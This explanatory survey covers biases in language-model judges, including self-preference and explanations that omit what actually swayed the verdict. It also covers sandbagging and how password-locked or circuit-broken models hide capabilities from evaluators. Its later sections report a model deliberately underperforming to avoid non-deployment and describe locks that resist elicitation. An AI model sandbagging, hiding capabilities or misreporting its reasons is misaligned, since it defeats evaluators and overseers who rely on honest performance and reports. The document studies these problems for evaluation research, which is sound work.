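The effect of style depends on the edit and the judge. Emotional rewrites had swayed GPT-4-Turbo in the tests by Ye and colleagues. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler edit, adding a few scholarly words to answers that Llama 3.1 8B scored from 1 to 10. The scores rose by about 0.17 points on average. A plausible academic citation raised them by only 0.02, although invented citations had changed many verdicts in the earlier tests, which were pairwise. An edit that barely changes a score may still decide a close comparison.

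Language should not matter when a judge only has to say which answer is correct. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using MMMLU, a multiple-choice test that professionals translated from English into 14 other languages. The researchers kept 11,478 questions whose options contained actual words in every language, and paired each correct option with a wrong one. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between the two and were told to disregard the language of the answers. Nearly all the tests presented the answers in both orders.

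When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges were close to chance. The gaps between languages were smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering, and largest in subjects such as psychology and business. The lower accuracy in some languages does not favour either answer.

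Zhou and colleagues tested judges for language bias by pairing an English answer with one in another language. They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the other answer was correct. A judge that was right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second would have a preference of +20 points. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always preferred English, but M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual judging, almost always preferred the language of the question.

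One possible explanation is that judges favour predictable text, and English is the language they have seen most. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T),

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. A fluent, familiar answer has low perplexity.

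Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). For M-Prometheus-14B, adding the answers' languages to the regression improved the predictions most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. With the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

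Fluency therefore seems to explain some but not all of the language bias. The unexplained share is uncertain because perplexity was hard to measure. GPT-4.1 first had to reword each option in the judge's usual style, and the researchers could not check the rewordings by hand. They warn that errors in the rewordings would lead them to underestimate the effect of perplexity and overestimate the effect of language.

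### Labels and stated reasons

Information about an answer can also affect a judge's score. When Xu and colleagues put "GPT-2:" in front of otherwise unchanged answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored them 0.38 points lower on average, while "GPT-4:" had almost no effect.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari et al., 2026) also checked whether judges mention such labels when they explain their verdicts. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a Reddit community for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, the prompt gave an invented fact about each text, such as that it dated from 1950 or that its author was uneducated. Six judges chose the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels, kept the texts in the same order and asked again.

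The table shows three judges' results on the stories. A shift of 16 means that the judge chose the first story 16 percentage points more often when that story had the row's first label than when it had the second. The last column gives the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Labels | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B | Label mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New / old text | 16 | 71 | 14 | 0% |
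| Educated / uneducated author | 8 | 65 | 46 | 1.5–5.5% |
| Human / language model | 16 | 25 | 11 | 0% |
| Old / young author | 8 | 29 | 15 | 0% |
| Male / female author | −2 | −6 | −2 | 0% |
| Black / white author | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0% |

The largest shift was 74 points, for Qwen3-235B on the authors' education. The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that change, but the tables report a net shift, which would be 0 if ten verdicts moved towards men and ten towards women. The small net shifts for gender and ethnicity are therefore evidence against a consistent preference, but individual verdicts may still have changed.

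Some of the labels are somewhat relevant. A 1950 answer to a science question may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. This could explain why the shift towards newer texts was larger for factual answers than for stories, both in GPT-4o (30 points against 16) and in Llama 3 70B (37 against 14). It does not explain Claude 3 Haiku's strong preference for stories dated 2025.

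Averaged over all judges and labels, only 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% of those for stories mentioned the label. Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the authors' education for 76% of factual verdicts but only 13% of story verdicts, although that label shifted its story verdicts by 74 points.

A judge's mention of an attribute was not good evidence that it influenced the verdict either. Qwen3-235B brought up the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but the net shift was only 3 points. Someone relying on the judges' explanations would have missed most of the strong effects and might have suspected a bias where there was little sign of one.

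The reply format may have contributed, because the prompt listed the choice before the reason. If a judge writes in that order, its explanation cannot be the reasoning that led to the verdict, and a brief reason leaves out a lot anyway. A judge that reasons at length before choosing might mention the labels more often. Explanations are still useful for catching substantive errors, such as GPT-4's wrong total for the bookstore bill, but changing the label and rerunning the judge is a safer way to find out whether the label influenced the verdict.

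### Bias in a judge's activations

When the judge is an open model, researchers can also look for bias inside it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Xu and colleagues studied the activations of three judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B.

They started with answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of cue, each in a positive and a negative version. One negative cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Across seven judges, negative cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Positive cues had much weaker effects, and some lowered scores. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored answers lower when told that 92% of reviewers had found them helpful. The main exception was a claim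 that the answer had been carefully revised, which raised Llama's scores by almost 0.8 points.

To find out what a cue changed inside the judge, Xu and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the prompt with and without the cue. They used only cases in which the cue had moved the score substantially, with a threshold of two points. The typical difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction, v, for each kind of cue. They then changed the activations of one layer while the judge was running:

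h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original list of activations and α sets the strength and sign of the change.

For three negative cues, adding the cue's direction v while the judge graded an ordinary answer lowered the score as if the cue were present. Subtracting v while the judge graded an answer with the cue brought the score back close to its original level. Random directions of the same size had effects at least ten times smaller, so the result was not just due to disturbing the model. The direction for a different cue had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the right one, but still clearly larger than that of a random direction, so the cues seem to act on the judge in partly overlapping ways.

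The directions also helped to predict which answers would lose points because of a cue. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, a simple predictor correctly ranked an affected answer against an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that saw only the text was correct 63% of the time.

There is less evidence that each bias has a single direction. Xu and colleagues estimated the directions with two families of methods, whose results had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65. That is far more than chance, but it means the directions were about 50 to 57 degrees apart. The researchers estimate that each bias involves three to five directions. They claim only that moving the activations along v is enough to change the score, not that the cue normally changes it this way.

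Xu and colleagues do not propose this as a way to correct judges. They subtracted v from answers that they knew contained a cue, but in practice a judge would first have to detect the cue, and subtracting v from an ordinary answer might inflate its score. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to users. Each judge graded one answer at a time, so the experiments did not test what happens inside a judge when two answers swap places.

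## Preference for a model's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of a model from the same family, more than their quality warrants. A strong model often does write the better answer, so a judge that picks its own isn't necessarily biased. If a judge picks its own answer in 80 of 100 comparisons with a weaker model, that could reflect bias, better answers or both.

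An answer key can separate the two. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's votes by whether its own answer was really the better one. Let a be the share of comparisons in which it was, m the rate at which the judge then votes for itself, and u the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse. The win rate the judge gives itself exceeds the one it deserves by

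(1 − a)u − a(1 − m).

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is not better, and the second is the share in which it votes against its own better answer. Suppose the judge's answers are better in 70 of 100 comparisons, and it votes for itself in 63 of those 70 and in 17 of the other 30. The difference is 17 − 7 = 10 points. If it had voted against 17 of its better answers instead of 7, the difference would have been 0, even though it still voted for itself 17 times when its answer was not better.

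### Comparing judges on the same answers

Most tasks given to judges have no answer key, so another approach is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared pairs of answers from the four families to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text, so the experiment measures only a judge's preference for its own family.

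The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge had almost no gap (49.7% against 50.1%). But the judges as a group also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest, so the gaps alone don't show that Qwen is biased and Yi is fair. Across the four families, the correlation between the gap and the strength of the answers was 0.95.

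Each judge did, however, favour its own family's answers more than the other three judges did. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% of the votes and Yi's 42.1%, while the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

This method removes any difference in quality that the other judges can see, but the Qwen judge might notice real merits in Qwen's answers that they miss. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human labels to their regression, and the family effect did not shrink. This check is noisy because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Position bias also complicates the result, since 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. The researchers scored these as ties, which probably hides some of the family preference.

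Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) report a much larger figure in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They took definitions from five English dictionaries and four language models, and had the same four models judge 8,000 pairs without knowing which source wrote each definition. One judge had a self-preference of 73.3 percentage points. Labels can't explain this result because the sources were hidden, but differences in quality could, and the abstract mentions no independent standard for which definition was better.

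How well the design isolates the bias depends on the baseline for the 73.3 points. The baseline can't be a 50% win rate, because no win rate exceeds that by more than 50 points. If it is the other judges' verdicts on the same definitions, the comparison largely controls for quality. If it is the same judge's verdicts on other authors' definitions, the number has the same flaw as the 16-point gap for Qwen. The models' definitions were also shorter than the dictionaries', so a judge with a bias towards short definitions would favour its own along with those of the other three models.

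### Answers of equal quality

A third approach is to compare only answers of about the same quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) applied it to 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

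Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. The baseline is how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair. Self-preference is the rate at which the judge voted for itself minus this baseline.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
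|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were at the two extremes. Self-preference had no clear relation to the quality of a model's answers.

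Some of the individual results are doubtful. Yang and colleagues also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points, and seven of the 20 judges chose the better answer less than 80% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking chose it only 51% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a strong model. The prompt required a single-letter reply, which may have lowered the accuracy of a model built to reason at length.

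The pairs were also less equal than the 0.25-point limit suggests, because GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. On 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to tell apart, the scores matched the judgment of a panel of three human experts about whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of cases.

A bigger problem is that subtracting the baseline can't remove a general preference for a certain length or style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their formula counts each pair of answers from two other models twice, once with each answer as the designated one. When the judge is consistent, exactly one of these two counts is a success. The baseline is therefore about half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever length or style the judge prefers.

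If LongCat favors detailed answers and also writes them, it will exceed this baseline even if authorship makes no difference. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that it favors a kind of answer it seldom writes. Running other judges on the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did, would show whether they favor the same kinds of answers.

### Possible causes

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in 2024 that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In experiments with news summaries, they found that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated. But this doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since familiar phrasing could make a judge both identify a summary as its own and rate it higher.

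A judge may also favor its own wrong answers because it lacks the knowledge to see why they are wrong, in which case it would make the same mistake when grading another model's answers. Roytburg and colleagues tested this on questions where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's. They replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the competitor's, and asked the judge again. If the judge votes for its own worse answers more often than for the third model's, that is evidence of self-preference.

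On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of the vote on average and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so almost none of what most measures would count as bias was specific to its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' 42.7%, a difference of 19.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons repeating the experiments of four earlier papers, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded what the judges gave to other models' bad answers. The results were similar when the judge's answers were replaced only with other models' answers that made the same mistake.

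Individual judges can differ greatly from the average. On a set of mathematics problems, the control reduced measured self-preference by 98.8% on average, but Qwen2.5-72B still had a surplus of 20 points, measured on only 20 problems. Other models' negative surpluses offset it in the average. On MMLU, the surplus rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter version to 19.3 for the largest, so a more capable judge is not necessarily safer.

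Roytburg and colleagues also reran the 2024 experiments on news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries nearly half of the vote and other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more, which is the opposite of self-preference. However, the summaries were labelled as worse by GPT-5, a model from the same family as GPT-4. If GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's summaries, it would have labelled only the clearly bad ones as worse, and their quality would have justified GPT-4's lower vote for them.

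As further evidence for blind spots, the paper reports that judges were about as uncertain when grading their own bad answers as when grading other models'. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the vote,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the judge votes for the bad answer. This is weak evidence, because H(0.3) and H(0.7) are equal. A judge could give other models' bad answers 30% of the vote and its own 70% without any change in entropy.

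Judges may also favour text that they find predictable, which seemed to explain part of their preference for English. Awuni and colleagues found that the average perplexity was about 2 for answers from the judge's own model family and about 4 for answers from other families. Adding this difference to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

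Predictability and blind spots are hard to separate, because a judge also assigns a high probability to mistakes it would have made itself. Awuni and colleagues therefore describe the 61% as a statistical association, not as the share that predictability causes. If a judge only scores familiar text higher, a judge from another family should help, but if the question is too difficult for the first judge, a new one helps only if it can answer the question.

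### Reducing the bias

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the winner. They tested this on four of the judges that most favoured themselves. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at recognising a much better answer. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, to about 9 points, so the average reduction for the other three must have been below 20%.

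Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict is simpler but less reliable. In the same experiment, this sometimes slightly increased self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it tended to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, a paper from the AAAI conference, instead pull the judges towards their consensus. Their method builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

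K(r − p),

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the probability of winning that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 32 and p = 0.6, a win adds 12.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose K for every comparison and to replace the win or loss with a value r between 0 and 1. The network receives measures of how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winner closely resembles the judge's own answer, the network might set K to 10 and r to 0.7, so that the win adds only 1 point. Training needs no human labels, because it rewards the network for bringing each judge's ratings closer to the average of all judges' ratings.

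The researchers trained the network on verdicts from ten models, which also wrote the answers, and tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels. The correction raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

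However, the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89, higher than the corrected judges achieved. Anyone who can run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their original ratings. The correction is more useful for improving a single judge.

Both the average and the correction depend on the judges' biases cancelling out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, for example, their consensus will too, and the method may strengthen the bias. Judges may also prefer answers from their own model family, and three of the ten were versions of GLM, a model from ZhipuAI, where several of the researchers worked.

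Agreement among judges can be misleading. In one of the paper's experiments, removing the measures that involve the judge's own answer made the judges agree even more closely with one another, but their correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

### Claude's rating of its own role

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic classified 26% of the work as AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none as AL5.

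The ratings draw on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. It also acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The experiments on self-preference don't directly measure this risk, because they test judgments of which answer is better, whereas the index relies on judgments of how much of the work Claude did. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to reject its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues.

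The exact figure of 26% is the most doubtful part, because it depends on how the judge separates AL3 from AL4. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, so at least 64% was rated AL3. If the judge had wrongly rated a tenth of the true AL3 work as AL4, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be errors.

Leniency is a weaker explanation for the rise since February, because a lenient judge should have been lenient then too. This assumes that Anthropic used the same judge and similar records for both months, and that there was already a good deal of AL3 work in February. Other figures, such as the roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, do not depend on a judge's ratings.

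People could check the index by rating a sample of the same records themselves. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its measurements from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has already examined a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the main finding that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

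A speed-up of that size is consistent with a growing role for Claude, but it isn't enough to confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

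## Hidden capabilities and how they are elicited

Elicitation is meant to reveal what a target model can do, but a judge grades only the model's actual answers. If a model fails a chemistry test, safety evaluators have to find out whether it lacks the ability to pass or would answer well if prompted in the right way.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives informal definitions of exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. If such a prompt exists but an evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

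Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could look up the words. The boundary is vague, since a few translated words in the prompt, say three, show the model what kind of answer to give, while ten thousand amount to a dictionary.

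Under this definition, a capability can be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer. The definition excludes anything a model can do only after further training, because it is meant to cover what people could get from the model through prompts alone. Someone who can retrain the model may get more. Showing that a model lacks a capability is hard, since an untried prompt might still reveal it.

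### Four reasons for a low score

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability. It may also result from a poor prompt, which can confuse the model or lead to a worse answer for less obvious reasons. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The model may also have refused to answer, as chat assistants often do with questions about weapons or hacking, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

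Refusals are usually easy to spot in the transcript, but the other causes all produce wrong answers. If a model gets 25 of 100 four-option questions right, the score alone doesn't show whether it never learned the subject, misunderstood the format or chose wrong answers deliberately. A score of 4 would indicate hidden knowledge, because a model can avoid the right answers that consistently only if it can identify them.

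*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments on sandbagging. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, although it readily gave the correct answers under control instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied the instruction and the incentive, neither experiment shows how often models sandbag without them. Developers could also hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

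Evaluators try to rule out the harmless causes by changing the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance suggests adjusting prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals and misunderstandings, and recording every change. It also warns that elicitation can overfit and make a model look better than it is. For instance, if an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same forty questions and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

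### Methods of elicitation

The mildest methods change only the text the model receives. An evaluator can ask the model to reason step by step or to divide the task into parts. The evaluator can also write the first words of the reply and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Showing the model a few worked examples before the real problem goes a little further.

Tools and agent scaffolds change how a model gets from a question to an answer. A tool might be a web browser or a command line. A scaffold is a program that calls the model repeatedly, for instance to plan a task, carry out each step and revise the result. Some scaffolds also generate many answers and select the best, so they need a way to recognise it.

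Activation steering pushes the model's activations along a chosen direction, as in the experiments on biased judges. Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself and requires demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning requires only grades for the model's own attempts.

These methods can improve performance a lot. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the gains to those from training the model with 5 to 20 times more computation. This range matches the results of a review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most methods in the review gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

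The review measures each method's compute-equivalent gain,

gain = C′ / C,

where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the method. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times more computation to train, so the gain was over 20.

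| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times higher |
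| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark doesn't mean the model improved as much in general. For example, access to a calculator doesn't help a model answer history questions. The figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Many newer models reason step by step and use tools by default, so adding these methods now probably improves performance less.

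### Password-locked models

To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model they know has a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues create one by fine-tuning a model to do well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after each problem. 80% of the training examples for the weak behaviour had a wrong password in the prompt, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby". This presumably stopped the model from treating any odd sentence as the password.

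The researchers then tried to unlock the model without the password, using its performance with the password as the ceiling. For example, if a locked model solves 10% of the problems without the password and 70% with it, a method that raises the score to 64% has recovered 54 of the 60 missing points, or 90% of the gap.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Model it imitates without the password | Source of the grades |
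|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Running the program |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Answer key |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Similarity to a reference explanation |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key |

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning for at least 256 passes over a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using 4. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this is good evidence that the training brought out an ability the model already had.

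Eliciting the hidden capability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a complete program and is easier to memorise. A letter chosen from four options carries at most two bits, and a model can memorise a few letters without changing how it answers other questions. It is much harder for a model to reproduce a complete program without switching to the better behaviour.

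The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Some demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which was often wrong. The model unlocked with these did better than Llama 7B, but often much worse than it did with the password, however many demonstrations it saw. This is a problem for anyone testing a model more capable than the available experts. Greenblatt and colleagues say it weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

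Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and usually did so even when each area had its own password. The results on MMLU varied more by subject. If real hidden capabilities behaved the same way, evaluators could use harmless demonstrations to reveal a dangerous ability. But real hidden capabilities may behave differently, because a password-locked model has learned one simple rule for when to perform well.

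### Elicitation with grades alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested what happens when nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a good answer. One of their methods, called expert iteration, repeats three steps:

1. The locked model attempts 640 problems without the password.
2. The researchers keep the 64 attempts with the best grades, choosing at random among equal ones.
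3. They fine-tune the model on those 64 attempts.

They ran 50 rounds, which required 32,000 graded answers. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones scored 0.

If the locked model solves 10% of the problems, the first round yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, it yields only about 6, and wrong answers fill the other 58 places. The share of correct answers in the training set is still ten times higher than in the model's own output, so the next round can improve on it. At 0%, the first round yields no correct answers to reinforce.

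Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining mistakes, if the weak behaviour was good enough to begin with. They did worse on mathematics, where the model imitating Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution. Reinforcement learning failed on a model locked to produce random text.

Real hidden capabilities could be harder to elicit this way. The researchers had fine-tuned the weak models to imitate the strong ones, because the weak models otherwise often made no serious attempt at the task. The fine-tuning gave reinforcement learning some good attempts to build on, and a model that sandbags well might produce none.

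### The Elicitation Game

Fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes to a model, so a lock created by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that learned to combine simple functions. Unlocking took two to four times as much data when the models had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards, but it still worked.

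*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called circuit-breaking to make password-locked models harder to unlock. Ordinary password-locking trains a model to write different answers when the password is missing, and circuit-breaking also trains its activations to differ. The paper then compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on both kinds of model.

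On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques generally helped. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

Prompting may succeed as much because a model is weakly locked as because the prompts are good. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that results always depend on how well a model is locked. They made no special effort to make their own models resist clever prompts, so they advise against using those models to test prompting methods.

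The result for steering depends on how the steering is done. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the activations' position along a direction v to a chosen value t:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv,

where h again stands for the original activations and v has length 1. The middle term removes the current position, h·v, and the last one puts t in its place. The value of t comes from runs in which the model performs well.

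In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. The ability stayed hidden until the position passed about +31 and then appeared fairly abruptly. Adding 30 to the locked position would have moved it only to +2, which may explain why ordinary steering seemed useless.

With this method, Le and colleagues recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models. They also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third. On programming tasks, they recovered nearly all the gap in three models specialised in code and 39% in a general-purpose model.

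The evaluator still needs v and t, which in the main experiments came from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that an evaluator who knows the password has no need for elicitation, and uses prefilled replies as a substitute. When Le and colleagues didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of dangerous knowledge. Their method therefore shows that steering can unlock these models, but an outside auditor would get much weaker results than the headline ones.

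The method failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves. Recovery was −11%, so the model did slightly worse than before. Fine-tuning, which had been the most reliable method in *The Elicitation Game*, recovered no more than 19%. Models locked with the same technique can evidently differ a lot in how strongly they resist elicitation.

They also tested a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and the result depended on the scoring. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they required coherent answers.

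### What graded the answers

Most of these experiments used graders that make few mistakes. Le and colleagues graded answers against a key and programs by running them. *The Elicitation Game* used multiple-choice questions and programming problems, which code can grade. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors can find sandbagging models, used benchmarks with clear correct answers. It warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

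The main exception is explaining a program's mistake, where many wordings can be correct. Greenblatt and colleagues used an OpenAI model that converts text into a list of numbers, and accepted an explanation if its numbers were close enough to those of a reference explanation. They set the threshold by labelling 50 explanations by hand. The resulting grades were about as informative as GPT-4's ratings and much cheaper. They also considered GPT-3.5 as a judge, but it was less reliable at recognising that GPT-4's explanations were better than its own. That could be self-preference, or GPT-3.5 may have been too weak for the job.

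The experiments therefore show how well elicitation works when the grades are nearly always right, but not how well it works when a judge decides which attempts succeeded, as in automated elicitation. Suppose the locked model solves 6 of its 640 problems and a judge replaces the answer key. With a detection rate of 90% and a false success rate of 10%, the judge passes about 5 of the 6 correct answers and 63 of the 634 wrong ones. A training set of 64 drawn from these contains about 5 correct answers, almost as many as with the answer key.

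With the answer key, randomly chosen wrong answers fill the other 59 places, whereas with the judge, those places go to wrong answers that it accepted. Each round with the judge therefore also trains the model to produce more wrong answers of that kind.

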